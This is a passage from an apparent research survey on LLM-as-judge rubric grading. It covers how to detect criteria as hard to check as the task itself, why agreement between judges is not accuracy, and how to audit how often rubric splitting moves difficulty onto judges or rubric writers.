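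Evidence for the role of knowledge is strong but indirect. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 10 points when the samples came from Gemini instead of GPT-4o, as one would expect if the criteria worked partly as an answer key. But different samples also led the model to write and split different criteria, so better coverage could have produced some or all of the gain. DeCE can't settle this, because the judge had the expert answer with either method. RAND's decomposition can't either, because it mostly rearranged a rubric the judge already had.

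RAND's comparison on biology questions comes closest to testing the effect of separate checking alone. In both conditions, the experts' list gave the judge the same knowledge and the same items, each worth one point. Checking items separately helped the smaller models and slightly hurt the larger ones, which would fit with its main benefit being to stop a weak judge from losing track. But with 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

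A clearer experiment would grade answers to the same hard questions with an overall verdict and with separate checks, each with and without an expert's answer. Yeadon and colleagues have already run the two overall-verdict conditions on physics answers. The two conditions with separate checks would need criteria that cover the same points and differ only in whether they state the expected answer. If separate checks helped only when the criteria stated the answers, the benefit would come from the expert's knowledge. If they helped just as much without the answers, splitting the judgement into parts would have made it easier.

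## How to detect a criterion as hard as the task

The easiest way to look for criteria that a judge can't check is to read the rubric. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reviews medical benchmarks this way, using an existing taxonomy of rubric faults. But people and models easily overlook ungrounded criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised none in the 60 rubrics that Aich and colleagues had damaged by removing the answers. How hard a criterion is to check also depends on who applies it, so a proper test has to include the judge.

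### Grade with and without the answer

One test is to have the judge apply the criterion to the same answers twice, first as written and then with a reference answer attached. Experts must already have decided whether each answer meets the criterion. If the judge is much less accurate without the reference answer, it lacks knowledge that the criterion requires.

The result applies only to the judge tested. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, removing the solutions raised GPT-5.2's error much more than Grok 4.1's.

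A small drop is a good sign only if the judge is accurate with the reference. Otherwise, the judge may be ignoring the reference, as many judges did in the test with swapped football players, or the reference may leave most of the work undone, as the reference proofs did for the models that graded Olympiad solutions.

Some errors don't come from missing knowledge. For example, the physics judges rejected some correct answers over rounding or wording, and the reference didn't help. A clearer rule about tolerances would probably help with these errors.

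A wrong reference can make the test misleading. If the experts used the reference to label the answers, showing it to the judge will raise the judge's measured accuracy, because the judge will then make the same mistakes as the experts.

### Separate the questions the judge can answer

Another test is to have the judge answer each question itself before it sees any other answers. The tester uses an answer key to separate the questions the judge got right from those it got wrong, then compares how accurately the judge grades other models' answers in each group. If the judge is much less accurate on the questions it got wrong, the criterion is about as hard for this judge as the task. *No Free Labels* found that judges graded less accurately on questions they had answered incorrectly.

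In an invented example, a judge answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. It then grades one answer to each question on two criteria. Half of the answers meet each criterion, both for the 140 questions the judge got right and for the 60 it got wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy in each group.

| Criterion | Accuracy on the 140 questions it can answer | Accuracy on the 60 it can't | Accuracy on all 200 |
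|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is correct | 92% | 55% | 80.9% |
| The answer follows the required format | 96% | 96% | 96% |

When the judge can't answer a question itself, it does little better than guessing whether a solution is correct. The format criterion is a control. If answers to hard questions were longer or messier, and this made every criterion harder to apply, the judge's accuracy on format would probably fall too.

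The second group has only 60 questions, so the 55% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The judge's true accuracy on that group could be anywhere from slightly worse than guessing to about two thirds, but the 37-point gap between the groups is far too large to be chance.

The overall figure of 80.9% depends on what share of the benchmark's questions the judge could answer. With the same two accuracies, the average would be 90.2% if the judge could answer 95% of the questions and 66.1% if it could answer 30%. A judge's accuracy on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones.

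Lucky guesses make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the questions have four options, and the judge knows 120 answers and guesses the other 80. It will guess about 20 correctly, for a total of 140 correct answers. But its grading accuracy on those 140 questions will be about 87%, instead of the 92% it would be if the judge knew all the answers, because it doesn't understand 20 of them. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and counting only the questions the judge always gets right, removes most lucky guesses.

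Errors in the answer key make the gap look larger. When the key is wrong, a judge that answers correctly is counted as having answered incorrectly, and its correct verdicts on other answers are counted as mistakes. This is a risk with very hard questions, whose official answers are often wrong.

The test also needs a task the judge can attempt alone. For the criterion "The security analysis is complete", the tester could first have the judge review each program for flaws, then check whether the judge notices when a report omits a flaw the judge also missed.

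### Compare a weak judge with a strong one

The tester can also give the same answers and instructions to two judges of very different ability and compare their accuracy on each criterion. If the judges do equally well on "The answer is under 200 words" but their accuracy differs by 40 percentage points on "The diagnosis is correct", the diagnosis criterion requires an ability that the weaker judge lacks. To measure accuracy, the tester needs expert verdicts or a strong judge that they have good reason to trust.

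A grader that misjudges a criterion may be reading carelessly rather than lacking the ability to do the task. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made the same kinds of careless mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

To tell the two explanations apart, the tester can give the weaker judge the reference answer. If that judge then does as well as the stronger one, it probably lacked knowledge. If the gap between them stays the same, careless reading is more likely.

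Two judges can also score alike because neither can apply the criterion. On the easier criteria in the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 90% for the strongest judges. On the hard criteria, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, so the small difference between them is no sign that the criteria are easy. (Errors in the model-written labels may make these scores too low.)

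### Plant small errors

Software engineers check a set of tests by putting faults into a working program and seeing which ones the tests catch. This is called mutation testing, and it also works on judges. The tester takes a good answer, changes it so that it no longer meets one criterion, and asks the judge to grade it. If the judge marks that criterion as met, the result is a false pass. Nobody has to label the changed answer, because the tester already knows which criterion it fails.

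The error has to take competence to notice. In the swimming pool problem from the physics study, changing the final answer from 28 to 82 million newtons would be a poor test. The working would still lead to 28 million, so a judge could find the mismatch without knowing any physics. A better test would leave out the air pressure from the start and carry the smaller force through to the end, so that the solution is consistent with itself.

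*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with two kinds of edited responses. It rewrites some to clearly violate the rubric while keeping the same topic and structure, and makes others longer or shorter without changing their quality. A good judge should give the second kind the same verdict as before. The test needs these harmless changes because a judge that rejects everything would otherwise pass it.

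It also matters how many errors are planted. A judge that catches all of 30 planted errors could still have a true false-pass rate of nearly 10%.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues tried the method on diagrams of the concepts a piece of software has to handle. They planted 11 kinds of defect, such as a missing concept that the written description requires. They tested three models with two prompts each, and the method's results largely matched a manual evaluation of which combinations of model and prompt were better.

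The manual evaluation was difficult because the experts often disagreed. The judges reported 428 problems in unaltered diagrams, and pairs of experts gave the same first verdict on only 65% of them. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Planted errors are useful in a field like this because people can often agree that a change made a diagram worse even if they can't agree on which diagram is best.

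However, the original has to be sound, because removing an unnecessary concept from a diagram fixes a defect instead of creating one. The count of caught defects can also mislead. Delcourt and colleagues used a program to compare the judge's complaints with a description of the planted defect, so a judge that complains about everything is more likely to produce a match.

A judge may also miss a planted error because the rubric doesn't cover it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, use planted errors to find such gaps. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,000 tasks and derived 201 kinds of defect. For each new task, a model inserts relevant defects into a reference response, and another checks that they make it worse. The judge then scores both versions, and a defect counts as detected if

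ΔS ≥ δ_total, or Δs_i ≥ δ_item for at least one criterion i.

Here ΔS is the fall in the total score, Δs_i is the fall in the score on one criterion, and the two δ values are thresholds. The second condition prevents a large penalty on one criterion from going unnoticed in the total. If the scores don't fall enough, a model revises the rubric, and the revision stays only if it improves detection.

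The finished rubrics identified the preferred response in 57.3% of 703 pairs, compared with 49.8% for the best of six other methods. Revising a rubric can add a missing criterion or clarify a vague one, but it won't help if the judge lacks the knowledge to apply the right criterion already in the rubric. To find criteria as hard as the task, the tester should therefore plant errors that an existing criterion covers and check the verdict on that criterion.

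Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A planted error is often a single change to an otherwise correct text, while a model's misinterpretation of a problem tends to make its whole answer consistently wrong.

### Read the rubric against attempts that differ

In *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft paper, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for faults by applying a rubric to several attempts at the same task. In their invented example, a user asks a model to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums, and no changes to other sheets.

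The first attempt at the spreadsheet calculates the totals with formulas. The second pastes in the same numbers as fixed values, so the totals won't update when the sales figures change. The third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The first two get the same score because no criterion requires the totals to update. The third attempt's score depends on whether the judge counts restyling a heading as changing the sheet. Neither problem is obvious until someone compares the attempts.

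The method puts the verdicts in a grid, with a row for each criterion and a column for each attempt, and looks for four faults:

- a criterion is unfair if good attempts fail it;
- a rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers;
- a criterion is non-discriminative if every attempt gets the same verdict;
- a criterion is non-checkable if the evidence doesn't settle it, which can show up as verdicts that change when the judge is asked again.

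A criterion can be as hard to check as the task if the judge passes every attempt on it even though the attempts contradict each other. Suppose three attempts at the swimming pool problem give 4.2, 24 and 28 million newtons, and the judge passes all three on "The solution is correct". At least two of those passes must be false, and the tester can see this without knowing the right answer. When the attempts don't contradict each other, a row of passes isn't necessarily a fault, since every attempt may have met the requirement.

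Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their method on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched a reference workbook. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%.

Almost none of this gain comes from the repair step, which compares attempts. In a follow-up test on 105 wrong outputs from Astra, the rubrics passed 32.7% before that step and 32.1% after it, while the simpler rubrics passed 47.3%. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to how their system writes the first draft. The writer gets more detailed instructions and can see how the reference workbook differs from the original, so it already has the answer.

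When independent attempts all fail a criterion, the criterion may be at fault. Attempts from three model families led to repairs on 20 tasks where a check against a single attempt had found nothing wrong. Model reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

But the attempts can share a mistake, and at least one harmful repair led the rubric to accept an error shared by all three models. With repairs based on all three families, the rubrics passed 40.6% of the Astra outputs counted as wrong, though some of those may have been right where the reference was wrong.

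In any of the five tests, a criterion can look too hard when the judge isn't given the evidence it needs. In the study, the submitted workbooks contained formulas without their calculated values, so the judge sometimes had to work out the values itself. Recalculating the workbooks before grading removed about a third of the false passes and roughly halved the number of verdicts that changed between runs.

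### What an average hides

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. A judge is 98% accurate on nine easy ones and 60% accurate on the decisive one, "The solution is correct". Its mean accuracy is (9 × 98 + 60) / 10, or 94.2%. That sounds reliable, but over 100 answers the judge makes about 58 mistakes, and 40 of them are on the decisive criterion. Adding ten more easy criteria would raise the mean to 96.1% without making the judge any better.

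Evaluators should report the judge's accuracy on each criterion, and count false passes and false fails separately so that a judge that passes everything doesn't look accurate. Many rubrics contain criteria that apply to only one question, which leaves too few verdicts to measure accuracy on each one. Evaluators can instead group similar criteria, such as those that state the expected answer and those that don't, and measure accuracy for each group.

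They should also report mean accuracy weighted by each criterion's weight. In this example, if the decisive criterion has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, the weighted mean is 84.4%. That reflects the problem better than the unweighted mean of 94.2%, but readers still can't see from it that accuracy on the decisive criterion is only 60%, so it can't replace the separate figures.

Even when agreement is reported by criterion weight, pooling the systems can hide low agreement on the most important criteria. In the ResearcherBench test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the two judges' kappa for the strongest system was lowest on the core criteria, although across all three systems they agreed on 80.8% of core criteria and 74.2% of the least important ones.

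An overall score can also stay the same while the verdicts behind it change. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared judges from six model families by how well their scores on a whole set of criteria predicted preferences. On mathematics, the families differed by only 0.023 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The judges were much less alike on individual criteria, where the median correlation between a judge's scores and the main judge's was between 0.16 and 0.45, depending on the judge.

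### Why agreement is not a test

Agreement is not a substitute for accuracy, even though it can be measured without knowing the correct verdicts. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains why. Two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, but two who agree on everything may be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between.

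A judge's agreement with itself is the easiest kind to measure. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge the same medicine and science answers against the same criteria three times. On average, pairs of verdicts matched 94.9% of the time. Agreement was 88.9% for criteria that between 10% and 90% of answers met, where the verdict is harder to predict.

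If the judge makes random errors that are equally likely in both directions, 94.9% agreement means that they affect about 2.6% of its verdicts. The agreement rate doesn't limit how many mistakes the judge makes consistently, such as misreading the tax line on every invoice.

The study's main aim is to turn verdicts into better training rewards, using a method from exam design called item response theory. It models the chance that an answer meets a criterion as

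P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where z is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. With one small model, training on the quality estimated from the whole pattern of verdicts raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over training on ordinary rubric points.

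"Difficulty" here means how good an answer has to be before the judge is as likely to pass it as to fail it, not how hard the criterion is to check. If a judge accepts any confident legal conclusion, "The legal conclusion is correct" will count as easy. A low value of *a* can hint that a criterion is hard to check, since a judge that guesses will give verdicts unrelated to the answer's quality. But *a* can also be low because the criterion measures something that the other criteria don't.

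Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. They used five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. A model with no access to human ratings split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and rewrote the ones on which the judges disagreed most.

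| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: news summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat: conversation replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The judges' agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The datasets use different measures of agreement with people, so those figures aren't comparable across datasets.

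The gain in agreement among judges on SummEval is the only clear effect in the table. It depended on which criteria were rewritten, because rewriting the same number of less disputed ones left the judges' agreement almost unchanged. But the judges' agreement with the experts who had rated the summaries didn't detectably improve. On HealthBench and USR, no change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

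Han and Kim point out that their procedure can't determine which reading of an unclear criterion the human raters intended, so the rewritten criterion can reflect a reading that the judges share but the raters don't. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

They also planned to use a program for any criterion that a simple check could settle, but the model selected none of the 75 criteria for this. The only programs available checked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and words shared with the source text, so the result isn't evidence that all the criteria need a judge.

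In a preliminary check in the study, two judges gave the same wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion requires that a response not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response made up entirely of such questions. Haiku's verdict was "met" even though it had explained that the response should fail. The researchers noticed because they had written the response to be clearly bad, which is the same idea as planting an error.

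Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when they compared language models with decision models. In seven sets of ratings on graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This happened in the same number of sets when the language models reasoned for longer and when the researchers used more capable ones.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Some of the five tests still work, at least in part, when nobody can supply a correct answer.

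| Test | What it can do without a known answer |
|---|---|
| Grade with and without the answer | Nothing, because there is no reference to add |
| Separate the questions the judge can answer | Flag questions to which the judge gives conflicting answers when asked repeatedly |
| Compare a weak judge with a strong one | Show how many verdicts must be wrong, but not whose |
| Plant small errors | Show whether the judge notices that a change made the answer worse |
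| Compare attempts that differ | Expose false passes when the judge accepts contradictory answers |

Planted errors are probably the most useful of these, because the tester needs to know only that the changed answer is worse than the original, which is often possible even when the original isn't perfect. For example, a tester who doesn't know whether a long proof is correct can still delete a step that the rest of the argument depends on.

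Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate they can both be. Suppose they each give yes-or-no verdicts on a criterion for the same 100 responses and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong in each of those cases, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one judge therefore makes 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate. A tester who requires 90% from both knows that at least one has failed, though not which. If they disagree on 20 or fewer, this method can't rule out that both meet the standard.

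Corrada-Emmanuel extends this reasoning to larger groups of judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) demonstrates such an alarm on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, but only to illustrate how to use it, not to show that it is useful in practice.

The tester can also ask the judge about a criterion and its exact opposite. A judge that gives the same verdict on "The answer recommends aspirin" and "The answer does not recommend aspirin" has made a mistake, because exactly one of them is true. The reversed criteria that Bagaria and colleagues used were not always exact opposites, so an answer could fail both the original and the reversed criterion. Even with exact opposites, Haiku's mistake on the criterion about asking for information suggests that some judges mishandle the word "not", so the tester should read a few of the judge's explanations before attributing a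 mistake to a lack of knowledge.

For completeness criteria, capture–recapture can suggest how many flaws a report has missed, even when no full list of flaws exists. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the criterion alone. This method doesn't need correct answers either, but even a careful judge's verdicts can be partly predictable.

These checks can prove some verdicts wrong, but a judge can pass them all and still be wrong about the task. In the invented medical case, a judge could notice every planted error, reject contradictory diagnoses and answer opposite questions consistently, and still wrongly conclude that the man was having a heart attack. To measure how often its verdicts are right, someone has to find the correct answer in at least a sample of cases.

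## How often splitting moves the difficulty

No published study seems to have measured how often splitting a judgement moves its difficulty instead of reducing it. Four papers report related figures. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) introduced an early version of the fault taxonomy that Aich and colleagues later used. *Are We Grading Properly?* applied that taxonomy to medical benchmarks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the criteria of an investment-banking benchmark by what the judge has to do. Peng and colleagues recorded how many criteria they removed while building RuVerBench.

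| Source | Share | What it counts | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 42.1% of human-written rubrics, 46.7% of model-written ones | Rubrics with at least one ungrounded criterion | Experts |
| *Are We Grading Properly?* | 20.6% on HealthBench Professional | Ungrounded criteria | A majority of five models |
| *Are We Grading Properly?* | 11.5% on MentalHealthBench | Ungrounded criteria | One model |
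| Dücker and colleagues | 9.8% | Criteria that seem to need knowledge their text leaves out | One model |
| Peng and colleagues | About 6% | Criteria removed as ambiguous or unverifiable | The researchers |

### Faulty rubrics and faulty criteria

The highest figures are shares of rubrics, and a rubric is included if even one of its criteria is ungrounded. The share of criteria that are ungrounded is probably much lower, but it depends on how the faults cluster. Suppose every human-written rubric has ten criteria. If each affected rubric has just one ungrounded criterion, 4.2% of all criteria are ungrounded. If all ten are ungrounded in each affected rubric, the share is 42.1%, the same as the share of rubrics affected. If the faults are scattered at random, it is about 5.3%.

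The sample was also small. Qi and colleagues developed the taxonomy on 85 rubrics, but their percentages probably come from about 50, since they are all consistent with groups of 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics. With so few rubrics, the gap between 42.1% and 46.7% could easily be due to chance.

*Are We Grading Properly?* counts criteria, which is closer to the rate we want, but its labels come from models. Two models labelled the same 880 criteria from MentalHealthBench. One flagged 12.3% as ungrounded and the other 13.3%, but they flagged mostly different criteria. The rate is 3.5% if both models have to flag a criterion and about 22% if either one is enough.

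People who have studied the definition seem to do better at identifying ungrounded rubrics. The experts in the *RIFT* study agreed fairly well on which rubrics were ungrounded, with a kappa of 0.73. GPT-5.2 was given the same definitions with examples, but its F1 against the experts' labels was 0.444, lower than the score of about 0.62 from flagging every rubric. Measuring how much a rubric's total score varied across four answers to the same task worked better, with an F1 of 0.717, although Qi and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same rubrics they tested it on.

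Even a perfect count of ungrounded criteria would differ slightly from a count of criteria that are hard to check. It would include a criterion like "exactly 20 pages", which takes no skill to check, and could leave out a proof criterion that comes with a reference proof but still takes mathematical skill to apply.

### What bankers' criteria require

Dücker and colleagues describe the work needed to check criteria, whether or not the criteria are flawed. They took 24 tasks from a benchmark whose tasks take a junior investment banker five hours on average. A model sorted the 2,464 criteria into nine kinds of check. The most common kind, at 21.2% of the criteria, is recomputing a figure from its inputs and comparing the result with the agent's work.

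Many criteria in the benchmark state the expected value, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn", instead of just saying "Totals are correct". A judge can check an answer against that value without rebuilding the valuation. The researchers' own judge, an agent called Gandalf that can open the files and run code, was wrong on 7.0% of the recomputation criteria, compared with 9.2% of all criteria.

They also say that two of the nine kinds need knowledge missing from the criterion's text. They don't name the two, but their examples point to accounting conventions (4.6% of criteria) and to disclosures and strategic claims (5.2%). Gandalf's error rates on these two were 10.9% and 10.3%, only slightly above its average. It did worst on visual presentation (16.1%) and on tracing a value from one file or sheet to another (15.4%). By these figures, presentation and tracing account for about 44% of its mistakes,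 and the two knowledge-dependent kinds account for about 11%.

So on this benchmark, the judge mainly had trouble inspecting the files. Giving it a written guide to the field's conventions made no detectable difference to its overall accuracy. But this may only mean that the bankers who wrote the rubrics had already made the difficult judgments. The agents' files also came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, and stronger models might make subtler mistakes.

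### Why 6% is not the general rate

Before building RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria from the benchmarks they planned to draw on. Most were directly verifiable, and the main problem with the rest was the lack of a fixed reference. They removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Their exclusion rules also cover matters of taste and criteria that combine several independent conditions, so the share removed for lacking a reference must be smaller.

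Peng and colleagues chose benchmarks because people had already validated their rubrics, so some of the worst criteria had probably been removed before anyone counted them. A rubric that a model writes in seconds for a training run doesn't go through that validation.

Their definition of "verifiable" matters even more. A criterion qualifies if people can reproducibly label it yes or no from the task and the output. "Totals are correct" qualifies as long as the 30 invoices are in the task, because two careful people will add them up and reach the same verdict. A version that lists the correct totals also qualifies. Neither version would be among the 6%, even though the judge has to do the whole task in the first and the criterion's writer has to do it in the second.

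The true rate could therefore be well above 6%, or lower for a judge that finds most of these tasks easy. The figure doesn't conflict with the much higher one from *RIFT*, though both draw on the ResearchRubrics benchmark, because if 5% or 6% of criteria have a fault and the faults are scattered, about 40% of rubrics with ten criteria will contain at least one.

### Who is left with the difficulty

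Anyone counting how often splitting moves the difficulty also has to define "moves". The difficulty can stay with the judge in one criterion, or pass to the rubric writer or a tool. Sometimes no one can resolve it.

| What the criterion asks | Source of the difficulty | Who bears it | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice totals are correct (none listed) | Working out the answer | Judge | Grading with and without the answer |
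| The invoice totals match the listed ones | Working out the answer | Writer | Independent attempts that all fail, if the list is wrong |
| The physics solution is correct | Solving the problem | Judge | Separating the questions the judge can answer |
| The proof is correct (ordinary prose) | Noticing a missing reason | Judge | A planted gap in the argument |
| The proof is correct (formal language) | Checking every step | Tool, after someone writes the formal proof | A person reading the formal statement, if it is the wrong theorem |
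| The diagnosis is correct (before a scan) | Evidence that doesn't exist yet | No one | Follow-up of the patient |
| The security analysis is complete | Finding what is missing | Judge | A report with a known flaw left out |
| The agent read each file before editing it | Searching a long log | Judge, or a program | A planted violation |
| The information is the most up to date (no date given) | No fixed standard | No one | Verdicts that differ between judges |

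Splitting clearly helps with the agent's log. In most of the other rows, either somebody still has to do the hard part or nobody can do it. These are problem cases, so we can't tell from the mix of rows how common each one is.

A criterion's wording doesn't always show who has to do the difficult part. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deliberately leaves the answer out of the text of some criteria and stores it in a separate reference field, so anyone reading only the criterion would think the answer was missing. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the stored one, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization if the rubric says so.

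### Three different rates

How often splitting moves the difficulty can be measured as the share of criteria that are as hard to check as the original task, the share of the rubric's weight on those criteria, or the share of final verdicts that depend on them. These shares can differ greatly for the same rubric.

Suppose the tenant's rubric has ten criteria. Nine are easy to check, such as the word limit, and carry 1 point each. The tenth, "The legal conclusion is correct", carries 6 points. It is 10% of the criteria but 40% of the weight (6 of 15 points).

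Suppose an answer passes if it gets at least 70% of the points, which means 11 of the 15. An answer with the wrong conclusion can get at most 9, so it always fails. An answer with the right conclusion passes if it also meets at least five of the easy criteria. If 90 of 100 answers meet at least five, the judge's verdict on the legal conclusion decides whether those 90 pass, and the other ten fail either way.

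| Rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria | 10% |
| Share of weight | 40% |
| Share of final verdicts that turn on the hard criterion | 90% |

The last rate depends on the pass mark and the answers. Suppose 70 of the 100 answers meet eight or nine of the easy criteria, and the rest meet between two and seven. If the pass mark drops to 50%, the hard criterion decides the result for only the remaining 30. That isn't an improvement, because the other 70 now pass even if their legal conclusion is wrong.

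Real rubrics can have similarly uneven weights. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts give critically important criteria 8 to 10 points and important ones 4 to 7, so one critical criterion can outweigh two important ones. The hardest criteria seem likely to tend to be the critical ones, though nobody appears to have measured this. If they do, a count of criteria will understate their influence.

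The third rate can also rise during training, even though the rubric stays the same. Once a model reliably meets the nine easy criteria, its answers all get the same 9 points for them. Any difference in reward then comes from the verdict on the legal conclusion, the criterion the judge is worst at.

### An audit that would settle it

Researchers could measure the first rate by drawing criteria at random from many rubrics and having experts classify them. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used a partly similar method. Two people reviewed each sampled task and asked, among other things, whether the rubric's criteria rest on evidence the grader has. That question alone isn't enough, because a grader with all 30 invoices has the evidence to check "Totals are correct" but still has to do the sums.

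A fuller audit could work as follows:

1. Draw rubrics at random from several fields, including rubrics written by models, and then draw criteria at random from each.
2. Give two experts who can do the task everything the judge would see, including any reference field.
3. Have them decide separately whether someone who couldn't do the task could apply the criterion, and whether writing it required doing a substantial part of the task.
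4. Test a sample of their answers on real judges, by grading with and without the expected answer or by planting errors.
5. Record each criterion's weight, and check on real answers whether reversing the verdicts on the hard criteria would change the result.

The two questions in step 3 separate the judge's difficulty from the writer's. Without the second question, a benchmark could reach a rate near zero by having experts write every answer into the rubric. Step 4 is necessary because experts can misjudge what is hard for a model.

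For a share *p* and a margin of error *e*, the number of criteria needed at 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

If the true share is 10%, estimating it to within 3 points takes about 384 criteria. This assumes the criteria are independent, but criteria in the same rubric usually share a writer and a task. If the auditors take *m* criteria from each rubric and the correlation between them is ρ, they need 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many.

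The human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 criteria in a general set and 18.0 in an expert set. If the correlation within each rubric were 0.1, which is only a guess, an audit of whole rubrics would need to cover about 745 criteria at the general set's average size or 1,037 at the expert set's. The problem is worse for the banking benchmark. Its typical rubric has 104 criteria, so its 2,464 criteria would be worth only about 220 independent ones.

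Taking a few criteria from each of many rubrics is more efficient. Taking one from each would require only 384 criteria, but the experts would have to understand 384 tasks. With four from each, the same correlation raises the total only to about 500 criteria, drawn from 125 rubrics. At the pace of the RuVerBench labelling, 500 criteria would take about 100 hours, though tasks like the bankers' would surely take longer.

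The same sample could estimate the share of weight, but less precisely. If that share is around 40%, the margin of error is about 5 points, and uneven weights would widen it. Estimating the share of verdicts requires a separate sample of rubrics in which experts classify every criterion, because a hard criterion outside the four drawn could decide the result. With one answer from each of 100 such rubrics, the margin for a share near one half would be about 10 points, which is enough to tell whether hard criteria decide most verdicts or only a few.
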